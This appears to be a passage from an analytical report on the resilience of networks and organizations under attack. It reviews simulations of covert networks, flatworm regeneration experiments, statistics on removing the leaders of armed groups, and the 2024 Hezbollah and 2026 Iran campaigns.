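In *The topology of covert conflict*, Nagaraja and Anderson (2006) simulated repeated attacks on a scale-free network that began with 400 nodes. In each round, the attacker removed some nodes, usually ten, the defender received the same number of recruits, and the surviving nodes could then rearrange their links. The attacker knew the whole network, while each defending node had access only to its neighbours' information.

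Replacing lost members delayed the network's breakup but did not prevent it. An attack on the best-connected nodes disconnected the network in two rounds without recruits, three when recruits linked to others at random, and four when recruits preferred hubs. Recruitment brought the network back to 400 members after every round, but it did not restore the pattern of contacts that had held the members together.

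Nagaraja and Anderson then tried defences in which a node with too many links divides them among a group. In a ring, each member of the group links to two others, while in a clique, modelled on revolutionary cells, every member links to every other. Suppose a leader with 30 contacts forms a clique of ten. Each member takes over three of the contacts, so removing one member cuts three outside links instead of 30, and the other nine can still reach one another directly. A ring of ten divides the contacts in the same way, but two losses can split it in half.

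Betweenness centrality also gave the attacker a better way to choose targets than counting links. It measures how many of the shortest routes through a network pass through a given node. A person with only two contacts can score highly if they are the only connection between two large groups.

| Defence | Attack on the best-connected nodes | Attack on the most central nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits link at random | Largest connected group falls below half within three rounds | Much the same |
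| Rings | Network collapses after about 12 rounds | Much the same |
| Cliques | Network stays connected throughout | Network splits at round 14, then about 200 nodes stay connected |
| Delegation | Slow to take effect | Break-up delayed by about 14 rounds |
| Delegation, then cliques | Not reported | Larger connected group than with cliques alone |

Larger cliques did better. Against the attack on central nodes, cliques of eight kept about 150 nodes connected and cliques of 20 kept almost 300. In delegation, an overloaded node introduces two of its neighbours to each other and drops its own link to one of them. Delegation helped only if the network began it early, for instance 20 rounds before the first attack. A network that had not prepared this way collapsed within two or three rounds unless it formed cliques at once.

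These results come from one kind of network and a few dozen rounds, and they assume that the defender can add links freely. A clique of 20 needs 190 internal links, which would require many secret meetings. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Robustness of Networks*, Kim and Anderson therefore gave each new node a fixed number of links and did not let the defender rewire old ones. They tested 15 networks of roughly 600 to 1,600 nodes, including a company's email, political blogs and American airports. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker removed ten nodes and the defender added ten.

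The best defence overall, called balanced replenishment, was to link recruits mainly to nodes that few routes passed through. In a sparse random network of 584 nodes, this kept the largest connected group at full size for all 100 rounds. When recruits were linked at random or mainly to hubs, that group lost half its nodes within 40 rounds. In the denser networks, balanced replenishment worked even when recruits had only half the usual number of links.

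Balanced replenishment failed in a hierarchical network resembling the internet, where a few gateways joined separate clusters. The first ten removals disconnected the network completely, and the new nodes that reconnected the clusters became gateways and so the obvious next targets. But when the defender could add more nodes than it lost, balanced replenishment became the best defence there too. Regrowth that only matches losses may be too slow to save a network with a few critical connections, even when slightly faster regrowth would save it.

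Kim and Anderson also assume that the defender has no record of which nodes and links have disappeared. They note that with such a record, the best strategy might be to restore the network as it was. This is a large omission for human institutions, which usually have staff lists, procedures and people who remember how things worked. Kim and Anderson warn, however, that extra links can hurt an insurgent group, because a well-connected informer can betray more people.

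### Attackers who cannot afford everything

In both Cambridge models a hub costs the attacker no more to remove than any other node. In practice a president has more bodyguards than a postman. Annibale, Coolen and Bianconi (2010), in *Network resilience against intelligent attacks constrained by degree dependent node removal cost*, gave the attacker a limited budget and made the price of a node depend on its number of links, $k$. They measured damage by how well the network could still sustain collective behaviour, such as oscillators keeping time with one another. In their main measure a node contributes in proportion to $k(k-1)$. If removing it costs $\phi(k)$, the attacker gets the most damage for the money by starting with the nodes that have the highest ratio

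$$\frac{k(k-1)}{\phi(k)}$$

The cost of attacking a node with $k$ links was $\phi(k) = k^{\zeta}(k-1)$, which reduces the ratio of damage to cost to $k^{1-\zeta}$. With $\zeta = 0$, a hub with ten links gives the attacker 10 units of damage per unit of cost and a node with two links gives 2, so the attacker should target hubs first. With $\zeta = 2$, the hub gives only 0.1 and the small node gives 0.5, so the attacker should leave the hubs alone. With $\zeta = 1$, every node gives 1, so knowing which nodes have the most links doesn't help the attacker.

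Once the resources needed to remove hubs rose steeply enough, hub networks withstood the best possible attack better than evenly linked ones did, reversing the earlier finding. Even when hubs were fairly easy to remove, the best defence was often to have more of them. For a network the size of the human protein network, with 9,306 nodes, the best design the researchers found was a tight core of nodes with 192 links each, with no links among the remaining nodes. The attacker could destroy part of the core but ran out of resources before finishing.

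This is redundancy, and it works only because the attacker's resources are limited. Annibale and colleagues exclude what they call the "destroy-all" attack because they consider it realistic to assume that no attacker would have the resources for it. That is reasonable for a virus in a cell or a hacker with limited time, but it means their results are not evidence that a network could survive an attack on everything at once. Their networks also don't regrow, and a design that was best against attacks on hubs did rather badly when the attack targeted other nodes.

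### Simulated police raids

Police records allow researchers to run similar experiments on real networks. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot used criminal intelligence data to simulate removals from a Dutch criminal network, and the network recovered. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), researchers working with the Dutch National Police modelled how transporters, brokers, financiers and coordinators change their relationships when the authorities intervene. Arresting key people, or persuading them to give up crime, could fragment the network, but the fragments regrouped into smaller, more specialised groups.

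Diviák (2024), in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, simulated the disruption of a real street gang and warns that recovery may strengthen its cohesion. The target would gain this benefit only from a partial attack, since some members must survive to become more cohesive.

The scale of the attack also changes which method works best. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an online drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing structurally important users was effective on a large scale, but when only a small part of the market was at risk, it deterred fewer buyers and transactions than removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compared five kinds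 of police intervention, both when the network adapted and when it did not, and found that removing people with high betweenness centrality disrupted the network in the fewest steps.

Some criminal networks seem to have little redundancy but a strong capacity to regrow. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparisons in which networks built on personal contact, such as those of the Mafia, were more fragile under targeted attack than decentralized or ideological ones but often recovered faster. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, on the Sicilian Mafia, suggests a reason for the faster recovery. Replacements are often socially close to the people they replace, because criminal ties tend to start from existing ones such as kinship. A cousin can quickly take over from an arrested man, unless the police arrest the whole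 family on the same night.

The networks in these simulations are drawn from police files and have the same gaps. Lambiotte (2025) describes data on covert networks as often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable, with surveillance of large organizations missing critical communications. The simulated attacker knows every node in the model, but the model may omit the people who would rebuild the real network. A later section covers evidence from real armed groups, which avoids this problem but has others.

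### Restarting a network that has stopped

An attack can also leave nodes intact but inactive. Many power stations need outside electricity to start, so after a total blackout a grid may produce no power even though every station and line is in working order. Engineers get around this with a few stations that can start on their own and then supply power to neighbouring stations.

Sanhedrai and colleagues (2022) study when restarting a single node can revive a whole network in *Reviving a failed network through microscopic interventions*, and *Sustaining a network by controlling a fraction of nodes* (2022) addresses the related problem of keeping a network active. If every node starts up as soon as one neighbour is running, a single restarted node eventually revives everything connected to it. If every node needs two running neighbours, the same restart revives no other node, however many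 links engineers have repaired. This resembles the minimum viable size in the Allee effect, except that the network has too few active nodes rather than too few members, and a restart is possible only where the nodes still exist.

Damage can also spread while repairs are under way. In *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2015) modelled networks that depend on one another, so that failures in one cause failures in the next. Repair crews worked outwards from the largest connected group in each network, restoring each failed neighbour with a certain probability. Depending on the damage and on that probability, the system survived without repairs, survived only with them, or collapsed despite them. Even when repairs could save the system, the crews needed a connected group to start from.

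### Striking everything in one round

None of the simulations described here combines regrowth with an attacker who can remove everything in one round. Albert and colleagues in effect simulate a single strike of any size, but nothing grows back. The two Cambridge models allow regrowth but limit the attacker to a few nodes at a time. Over 100 rounds, Kim and Anderson's attacker removes 1,000 nodes, more than the 600 in a typical network, but often achieves nothing because it never removes more than about 2% at once. If it removed all 600 in the first round, new nodes would have none to connect to.

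Raising the attacker's budget in these models would not settle the question either. In Nagaraja and Anderson's game, recruits arrive from outside even if nobody is left to recruit them. They suggest tying recruitment to past success as future work. Their defender also cannot reconnect two parts of the network once they have separated, whereas people can walk to the next town and knock on doors. The first assumption favours the defender and the second the attacker, and it isn't obvious which matters more after a very large strike.

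Kim and Anderson's results allow a rough estimate of when the survivors of such a strike would lose touch. In random networks, the largest connected group shrinks rapidly once nodes have fewer than two links on average. If everyone is in regular contact with 150 people and the attack kills 98% of people at random, each survivor has three surviving contacts on average, which is probably enough to keep most of them in one loose network. At 99% the average is 1.5, and at 99.99% it is 0.015, so almost no survivor would have a living contact. Organization would thus disappear while many people were still alive. The estimate is too pessimistic if people escape in groups, and too optimistic if the attack also cuts communications.

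### Flatworms without stem cells

Biologists have come closer to a total attack on regrowth in an experiment on the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, which can regrow its whole body from a small fragment. The experiment is only an analogy for an attack on a society, but it separates regenerative capacity from the survival of existing parts unusually cleanly.

The worm's stem cells, called neoblasts, make up as much as a third of its cells and are the only adult cells known to divide, according to *Articulating the “stem cell niche” paradigm through the lens of non-model aquatic invertebrates*. *Embryonic origin of adult stem cells required for tissue homeostasis and regeneration* reports that a radiation dose of 6,000 rads destroys all of them and eventually kills the worm. The irradiated worm at first keeps most of its cells, including those of its gut, muscles and nerves, but they wear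 out and are not replaced. In a 2011 experiment, tissue began to disappear from the head after about two weeks, and all 78 irradiated worms left untreated died after about six. Losing only its stem cells therefore kills a worm that could otherwise have recovered from losing most of its body.

The experimenters then injected each of 130 irradiated worms with a single cell from another strain, chosen as a likely neoblast. Seven worms (5%) survived and regrew their lost tissue. The experimenters bred three of these into new strains, and genetic tests showed that descendants of the injected cell had replaced the host's own tissue. Many injections missed. When the experimenters checked 60 worms straight after injection, only 20 contained a stem cell. If the same proportion held for the 130, about one in six of the worms that received a stem cell recovered. Lines that start from a single founder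 often die out by chance, as in the birth-death process. *Prospectively Isolated Tetraspanin+ Neoblasts Are Adult Pluripotent Stem Cells Underlying Planaria Regeneration* also reports rescuing irradiated worms with single transplanted cells.

At a lower dose of 1,750 rads, 78% of the worms had lost every dividing cell, while the rest had a few small clusters, each probably grown from one survivor. The experimenters compared the number of clusters at various doses with the number of worms that recovered. They estimated that three to five surviving stem cells could be enough to restore a worm's ability to regenerate, so an attack would have to kill almost every stem cell to prevent regrowth.

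There is some doubt about which neoblasts can rebuild a worm. *Microtubule-associated protein 1B is implicated in stem cell commitment and nervous system regeneration in planarians* notes that later work has questioned whether the neoblasts with this ability form a distinct group with its own active genes. This doesn't undermine the rescues, but it affects how far the comparison with people goes. If only a few neoblasts could rebuild the worm, they would resemble a small group of irreplaceable experts, whereas if most could, they would resemble a population in which almost anyone can learn a new trade. People are probably somewhere in between, since most can learn to farm but few could restart a chip factory. Radiation also reaches every cell of a small worm without anyone having to locate them, which makes total coverage far easier than it would be against people.

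The rescued worms received their new stem cell from a donor, and humanity as a whole could not count on such outside help. The injected cell needed weeks to multiply, so the experimenters used hosts from a strain that lives longer after irradiation. The host's remaining tissue could not save it, but kept it alive long enough for the new cells to take over. If a society still had people able to rebuild, stores of food, fuel and medicine would likewise keep it alive while they did so.

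## Statistics on groups that lost leaders or members

Governments have killed or captured the leaders of hundreds of armed groups since the Second World War, so researchers can count how often the groups recovered. Of three large datasets on the question, one suggests that groups that lose a leader collapse less often than others, while the other two suggest that the loss makes defeat or collapse considerably more likely.

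The political scientist Jenna Jordan collected 298 incidents from 1945 to 2004 in which states targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. She published them in a 2009 paper, *When Heads Roll*, which University of Chicago Magazine describes in *Rethinking the rolling heads*. After Osama bin Laden's death, she summarised them in *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* for the Combating Terrorism Center. Of the groups that had lost a leader, 53% fell apart, while 70% of those that had never lost one were no longer active. Jordan concluded that removing leaders is ineffective and sometimes counterproductive.

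Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, studied 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. He used survival analysis to estimate a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a group still active at the start of a year ends during that year. Losing a leader multiplied this rate by 3.6 to 6.7, depending on how long Price assumed the effect to last. If 5% of groups that had not lost a leader ended in a given year, 18% to 34% of comparable groups that had lost one would end.

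Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, studied 90 guerrilla conflicts and found 118 attempts to kill or capture a top insurgent leader, of which 46 succeeded. Governments were 32 percentage points more likely to win in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed. This is a large difference, since they won only about 5% of campaigns in an average year.

| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
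|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1970–2008 | 1975–2003 |
| Sample | 298 incidents of leadership targeting | 207 terrorist groups, 204 removals of top leaders | 90 campaigns, 118 attempts on top leaders |
| Outcome | Whether the group fell apart | How long the group lasted | Whether the campaign ended, or the government won, that year |
| Comparison | Groups that never lost a leader | Groups that had not yet lost a leader | Years in which an attempt failed |
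| Result | 53% fell apart, against 70% | Hazard rate 3.6 to 6.7 times higher | End 27 points more likely, victory 32 points |

### Why the results differ

Jordan's comparison could produce her result even if losing a leader had no effect, because the state has more time to remove the leader of a group that lasts longer. Suppose 100 groups form at the same time, half lasting two years and half lasting twenty. Each year the state has a 10% chance of removing any group's leader, and doing so doesn't change how long the group lasts. After ten years, about 23% of the groups that had lost a leader would have ended, compared with 70% of those that had not, so losing a leader would seem to protect groups.

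Price largely avoids this problem by counting a group as intact until the year it loses its leader. Even in his raw figures, unlike in Jordan's, groups that had lost a leader were more likely to have ended. By 2008, 71% of them had, compared with 58% of the rest. His choice of groups may account for part of the difference between his results and Jordan's. With a few exceptions, he included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. This excluded many small groups that faded away after an attack or two without anyone pursuing their leaders. Any such groups in Jordan's data would raise the collapse rate among those that never lost a leader.

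The time allowed for collapse also matters. Price criticised Jordan for counting a decapitation as successful only if the group ended within two years. In his own data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended that quickly. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replied that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused the decline. Both have a point, since a short deadline misses slow damage and a long one can count declines that the attack didn't cause.

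An "ending" can also mean different things. Price counted a group as ended if it went two years without a violent attack. He dated the end of the FMLN, a coalition of guerrilla groups in El Salvador, to its 1991 peace agreement with the government. The FMLN stopped fighting but kept its members, became a political party and later won the presidency.

The hardest problem with these statistics is that attackers choose their targets and timing. A government may catch a rebel leader because it is already winning, in which case it would have won anyway. Or it may go after the leader because the rebels are growing stronger, which would make the attack look useless or harmful.

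If the apparent effect of decapitation came entirely from governments targeting weak groups, leaders' deaths from illness or accidents should have made no difference, since no government had selected those leaders. Price tested this and found that groups whose leaders died in these ways were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader in this way. But he had at most 16 such deaths to study, and a result this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time if they had no effect.

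Johnston's comparison with failed attempts addresses the problem more directly. Governments choose when to attack, but luck often decides whether the attack succeeds. In 1916, for example, agents working for the United States poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee. He reportedly drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill. Johnston found that successful and failed attempts occurred in similar circumstances, as measured by democracy, national income, military strength and terrain. Only the country's population differed noticeably.

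None of these measures captures how united the rebels were. Johnston points out that followers sometimes betray their leader to the government. A movement that is falling apart probably has more informers, so attempts against its leader would succeed more often, and it would also be more likely to lose the war. Sometimes the defeat comes first. Johnston's list of successful decapitations includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lankan troops killed in 2009 after overrunning almost all of his territory. His death was more a result of the defeat than its cause. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones cannot remove this bias, because an army that has surrounded the last rebel stronghold is also more likely to kill or capture the leader.

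Johnston also compared successful and failed attempts with similar years in which governments made no attempt. Success raised the government's chance of victory by 29 percentage points, while failure lowered it by about two, too little to distinguish from chance. This is evidence against the view that failed attempts strengthen insurgents by angering the population. His evidence on violence is weaker, because removing leaders was associated with fewer deaths and attacks only after he adjusted for the region and the method used.

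Together, the studies make it likely that losing a leader does real damage to many groups, though probably less than Johnston's figure suggests. They also show that most groups survive the first two years.

### Which groups recover

Jordan and Price agree that young groups are the most vulnerable. In Jordan's data, groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader, and those active for more than 40 years always survived. Price estimated how far the loss multiplies the hazard rate of a group that is $t$ years old:

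$$8.76 \times e^{-0.073t}$$

By Price's formula, a new group is almost nine times as likely to end if it loses its leader, and a ten-year-old group about four times as likely. The formula still gives a factor of two at twenty years, but Price thinks there may be no effect by then. Johnston found no such decline. Removing a leader raised the chance of government victory by 28 percentage points in the first ten years of a campaign and by 46 points later, but the second figure is based on only 27 cases, and the length of a war is an imperfect measure of the age of the group fighting it.

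Jordan found that decapitation rarely works against groups with more than 500 members, while Price found that size made no significant difference. Price's raw counts are closer to Jordan's view than his conclusion is. By 2008, 44 of the 48 groups with fewer than 100 members had ended, compared with 93 of the 159 larger ones. His counts and conclusion may differ partly because his models adjust for other influences, such as the wealth of the state fighting the group.

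Jordan and Price may disagree less about religious groups than they appear to. Jordan found these groups hard to destabilize, whereas Price reported that they were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. But Price also found that religious groups were 77% less likely to end in general. If the fivefold increase applies on top of that reduction, as his description of the model suggests, the two nearly cancel out, since $0.23 \times 5$ is about 1.15. In the raw counts, 16 of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader ended, compared with 23 of 36 nationalist ones.

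*Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan, 2014) proposes a theory of organizational resilience in which some groups recover mainly because of bureaucracy and community support. Bureaucracy here means an administrative staff, a chain of command and stable rules, which older and larger groups are more likely to have. Supporters in the surrounding community supply money, recruits and places to hide.

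Bureaucracy provides redundancy through deputies who already know the leader's job, and regenerative capacity through a rule for choosing the next leader. The rule works even if the leader and all the deputies are dead, as long as some surviving members know it and accept its result.

Written rules also carry a risk. Price argues that clandestine leaders avoid them because a captured document can reveal how the group works and whom to look for. In this report's terms, written rules improve regrowth but may also increase the coverage of the next attack. Leaders also have a selfish reason to avoid them, since a trained successor is a potential rival. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, feared a coup and prepared nobody to command in his absence. His capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power. But Jordan objects that many groups accept the danger of keeping records,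 and cites al-Qaeda in Iraq, which developed a bureaucracy despite it.

Community support contributes almost entirely to a group's regenerative capacity, its ability to replace what it loses. Israel killed two successive leaders of Hamas, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004, and two years later Hamas won the Palestinian legislative elections. Jenna Jordan attributes the win partly to the schools and social services through which Hamas had built support, and partly to public anger at the killings. Other causes included voters' dissatisfaction with the rival party, Fatah. Still, Hamas could recruit candidates, officials and fighters from a population that the killing of two men hardly reduced.

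A group's beliefs can also survive its leader if enough people already hold them. Jordan argues that religious and separatist doctrines often have roots in a community, which passes them on without the leader's help. A doctrine that mainly one person understands is much more fragile. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo combined Buddhism, Christian apocalypticism and New Age medicine in a system that needed its founder to explain it. Its membership fell by more than 90% during the 1990s, the decade in which police arrested him. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, similarly concludes from cases in Algeria, Peru and Japan that removing a leader is most likely to work when the leader personally provides what the group needs to function.

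Price found that whether a group had one leader or several had no significant effect on how long it lasted. He admits that this is a weak measure of decentralization, so the result is only weak evidence against the usual case for it. Groups with allies, however, were up to 52% less likely to end than groups without them. Price expected this because allies can share resources and divide the state's attention. Like the donor in the flatworm experiment, an ally can also supply what a group can no longer produce for itself, but only if the attacker has left the ally alone.

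Price found that groups were more likely to collapse in years when they lost a leader, even without violence. A group's hazard rate was 4.7 times higher than normal in the year a leader resigned and 5.8 times higher in the year its members expelled one. It was 7.2 times higher when a leader was killed or captured, but Price could not distinguish this figure statistically from the other two. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from the difficulty of succession. However, trouble inside the group may cause both the resignation and the collapse, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a change of leader.

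### Drug cartels and the supply of successors

Drug cartels are violent and secret like terrorist groups, but they appear to replace their leaders much more easily. Price attributes this to money. A terrorist leader must inspire people to make sacrifices for a cause, which few candidates can do. When Andreas Baader, a leader of the West German Red Army Faction, went to prison, would-be successors with weaker ideological credentials failed to gain the same control, although some may have been better managers. A cartel boss mainly needs to run a profitable business, and the profits attract a steady stream of candidates despite the danger.

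Price cites a leaked American customs report from 2010, which concluded that removing key cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade. A joint American and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, but his death did not do catastrophic damage to the cocaine industry.

This evidence is more about the drug trade than the individual cartels. The Medellín cartel broke up, and its rivals took over much of its business. Rival cartels serve as redundant copies for the trade, while new bosses and recruits within each cartel are regrowth. A simultaneous attack on every cartel would remove the copies, but customers would still want cocaine and people would still be willing to supply it for money.

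Leaders and foot soldiers recruited from outside the organization fit the earlier model, in which the number of filled posts settles around $m/d$, the appointment rate divided by the loss rate. In that model, halving recruitment shrinks the organization as much as doubling the loss rate does. But arresting people twice as fast may achieve less, because each arrest leaves a well-paid vacancy that can attract another recruit and so raise $m$. To weaken a cartel lastingly, an attacker would therefore have to reduce the supply of willing recruits as well as remove current members.

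### One leader at a time

These datasets describe attacks made one after another. The 204 leader removals in Price's data were spread over 131 groups and almost four decades, an average of about 1.6 per group. Johnston's list includes five leaders of the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria, whom the authorities killed or captured in 1992, 1993, 1994 (two of them) and 2002. After each of the first four losses, the group had time to choose a new leader and still had lieutenants to choose from.

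Price and Johnston also left out leaders below the top rank, because public sources seldom identify them reliably. As Jordan points out, this makes it impossible to tell whether a state had already killed much of the upper leadership before it reached the person in charge. A group that appears to have collapsed after losing one leader may have lost thirty over the previous two years. If so, the loss of possible successors caused some of the effect attributed to that single death.

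Jordan's later book covers more of the hierarchy. According to a review from NDU Press (2023), she assembled 1,276 incidents from 1970 to 2016 and found that removing top leaders reduced terrorist activity more than removing the rank below them. That is useful to a state choosing whom to target next, but it doesn't show what would happen if the state removed both ranks on the same day. The combined effect might equal the sum of the two, or it might be much larger, because the lower rank normally supplies the replacements for the upper one.

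The survival of untouched branches is similarly weak evidence about a total attack. An article in War on the Rocks points out that bin Laden's death had little effect on al-Qaeda's affiliates in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. The American raid hit one house in Pakistan, so those affiliates kept their own commanders, fighters and weapons. Their survival shows redundancy working against an attack with very low coverage.

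Jordan's two causes of resilience suggest that widely understood rules and a supportive population would protect an organization from an attack on everything at once better than deputies or separate branches would. This is an inference from groups that lost one leader at a time. The campaigns against Hezbollah in 2024 and Iran in 2026 are a more direct test.

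## Two campaigns against whole leaderships: Hezbollah in 2024 and Iran in 2026

The statistics on decapitation mostly describe groups that lost one leader at a time. Two recent campaigns came closer to hitting a whole leadership at once. Within about two weeks in September 2024, Israel attacked the leaders, fighters and communications of Hezbollah, a Shia armed movement and political party in Lebanon. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel opened a war on Iran with strikes that killed the supreme leader and much of the military command. Both organizations still existed nine months after the second attack.

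Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in what it shows. Hezbollah's members want the group to look unbroken. Israeli officials may want it to look beaten if they are defending the last campaign, or dangerous if they are arguing for another. Many of these people spoke anonymously, and reporters could check little of what they said.

### Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024

Israeli intelligence agents say they worked on the first attack for about ten years, according to Michigan Public's *A Hezbollah commander describes battling Israel in Lebanon* (2026). They say a fake company in Europe sold Hezbollah pagers and walkie-talkies with explosives in the batteries. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded almost simultaneously, and the walkie-talkies exploded a day later. The explosions killed dozens of people. Hezbollah had many devices, but they were open to a common-cause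 failure because the attacker had built the same weakness into them before delivery. Israel also didn't need to locate the users, because they were carrying the explosives.

On 23 and 24 September Israel bombed about 1,600 Hezbollah sites and killed about 500 people, according to The Badil's *Distorted State*, which draws on interviews with four senior officials close to the group. On 27 September Israeli aircraft killed Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader for three decades, by dropping more than 80 one-ton bombs on the Beirut block under which he was meeting some of his top officials and an Iranian general. Similar strikes killed his successor, Hashem Safieddine, within days, according to *A year after losing Nasrallah, Hezbollah is beginning to regroup*, an Associated Press article published by Naharnet. Israeli ground troops invaded on 1 October.

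The share of the leadership that died is uncertain. The Associated Press reports only that Hezbollah lost most of its top leaders. *Whither Hezbollah?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that Israel dismantled the Jihad Council, which ran the military wing. It lists the chief of staff, Fuad Shukr, and the commander of the elite Radwan Force, Ibrahim Aqil, among the dead. Israel killed Shukr in July, seven weeks before the pagers exploded, so even the top commanders did not all die at once.

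A Hezbollah member called Wafik described what followed to the French newspaper Le Figaro. "For 10 days, no one answered calls," he said, according to Ynet's *Hezbollah is rebuilding following severe losses to Israel, report*. Only the fighters in the south kept operating, under emergency orders written in case the group lost its leader. About 1,200 of them died. After about two weeks, a team of Iranians arrived, led by Esmail Qaani, commander of the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards). Wafik said that they restored the military command in ten days but that the political posts stayed vacant.

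The ten days of repair therefore began only when the Iranians arrived. If Wafik's intervals are right and start with Nasrallah's death, Hezbollah had no working military command until about 21 October, more than three weeks after he died. It named his deputy, Naim Qassem, as leader at the end of October. Mohammad Fneish, a senior Hezbollah politician, described a smoother recovery, telling the Associated Press that the group filled every lost position in a relatively short time and carried on fighting.

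Losing contact also kept some people alive. In *How Hezbollah rebuilt while its enemies declared it dead*, a source told Chamseddine that certain commanders had survived the air strikes because "They did not pick up the phone." Hezbollah concluded that Israel could track its members in real time. It largely stopped using all three of its communications networks for sensitive matters, so the second and third had been worth very little as spares. The units all needed communications to fight together, but Israel could use those communications to find people, so a commander who stopped answering was much harder to find but could no longer coordinate anything.

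### Whether the delay gave it time to regroup

Two officials close to Hezbollah's military operations told The Badil that the group nearly disintegrated in these weeks. They said it survived for two reasons. Israel did not invade until 1 October, a week after the heaviest bombing, and hundreds of fighters on the border, cut off by the communications blackout, died in their positions instead of retreating, which delayed the Israeli advance while a defence formed behind them.

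The dates fit poorly with the first explanation. Israel killed Nasrallah during that week of delay, and according to Wafik nobody answered calls until about 7 October, six days after the invasion began, so the centre of the organization can't have regrouped much before the troops arrived. Local units may have used the week to move and hide weapons, but the officials don't say so. Nasrallah would also still have been leading Hezbollah if Israel had invaded on 24 September, so it isn't clear that the group would have been weaker then.

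The second explanation fits the dates better, and one of Chamseddine's sources gives much the same account, calling the border fighters "walking martyrs" who saved the party. But this is also the version that a movement with a cult of martyrdom would most like to be true. The Institute for the Study of War judges in *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) that Hezbollah could not organize a serious defence of southern Lebanon that autumn and never meaningfully disrupted Israel's operations there. If that is right, the invasion stopped where it did mainly because Israel had chosen limited aims. Chamseddine's sources partly agree. They think Israel halted because it expected Hezbollah to be finished off by political pressure, and because it would have lost more soldiers by going further.

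The longer pause afterwards probably mattered far more than the week in September. A ceasefire took effect on 27 November 2024, and Chamseddine's sources say that rebuilding began the next day. By mid-December 2025, they say, military commanders had told the leadership that they had rebuilt everything they could. The account of a near-miraculous recovery in ten days concerns Hezbollah's chain of command, while the account of a gradual recovery over twelve months concerns its tunnels, weapons and trained people.

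Israel kept striking Hezbollah almost daily during those months, killing almost 400 members by The Badil's count. Reuters counted about 500 dead of all kinds, some of them Iranian. That is roughly 30 a month. The Institute for the Study of War puts basic training for a Hezbollah fighter at 33 days and estimates that a new recruit could be flying attack drones after about two months. A movement with tens of thousands of members and a large community to recruit from can easily replace 30 people a month, so in the birth-death model the strikes raised the loss rate but left it well below the replacement rate. They may have hurt Hezbollah more than the totals suggest if most of the dead were engineers and commanders. An official close to Hezbollah's political wing told The Badil that the leadership chose not to answer the strikes so that the rebuilding would attract less attention.

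Israel also missed some buildings and tunnels. Another of The Badil's sources, an official close to the military wing, said that Hezbollah's planners noticed from the pattern of strikes that Israel had hit infrastructure built before a certain date and almost nothing built after it. In other places, bombs had sealed the entrances to tunnels that were still sound inside. If this account is accurate, much of the "rebuilding" consisted of digging out what the attack had missed or only disabled.

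### The reservoir in Iran

Hezbollah had help from outside the area under attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had helped to found it in 1982, and in 2024 Israel killed a few of their officers in Lebanon but left the Guards intact. Iran could therefore send experienced commanders to replace those Hezbollah had just lost, which is much quicker than training new ones.

Accounts differ on when the Iranian help came and what it did, and almost all the sources seem to credit the reform to the people they knew best. Two sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Ynet as *How Iran's IRGC rebooted Hezbollah to be ready for war*, that about 100 Guards officers arrived shortly after the November ceasefire, not in October. Qaani may have brought a small team before the larger one arrived. The Reuters sources also say that Hezbollah, at the Iranians' urging, replaced its hierarchy with small units that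 knew little about each other. Chamseddine's sources credit Hezbollah's own surviving commanders, who wanted to return to the methods of Imad Mughniyeh, a commander killed in 2008. A field commander who called himself Jihad credited Qassem in an interview with American public radio.

Hezbollah may have lost some of its independence in the process. In February 2026 the Saudi-owned network Al Arabiya reported that Guards officers were effectively running the group. Kleiman (2026) repeated the claim in an Israeli newspaper article, *Hezbollah braces for war as IRGC takes command*. Saudi and Israeli media both have reasons to portray Hezbollah as an Iranian tool. But Clingendael, a Dutch research institute with less at stake, also found in *From shock to adaptation* (2026) that Hezbollah had increased its coordination with the Guards.

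This dependence was partly tested in March 2026. Lebanon's government asked Iranians linked to the Guards to leave, and on 7 March more than 150 Iranians, including members of the Guards, flew from Beirut to Russia. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News includes this detail from Reuters in *كيف أعاد الحرس الثوري بناء قيادة حزب الله بعد ضربات 2024*, its report on how the Guards rebuilt Hezbollah's command. Hezbollah kept fighting for more than three months after the flight. That suggests it no longer needed its advisers in Lebanon, although a senior Lebanese security source believed that Iranians were still helping to manage the war.

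By then Iran was under attack too. The Belfer paper argues that Tehran had to focus on its own survival and drastically cut the money it sent. Yet Hezbollah later received tens of millions of dollars from Iran for its military and around $200 million for displaced families, according to *Hezbollah rearming for possible renewed conflict with Israel, Lebanese sources say*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Iran was attacked seventeen months after Hezbollah, which gave Iran time to rebuild Hezbollah first, whereas an attacker that strikes everything at once would have hit both in the same week.

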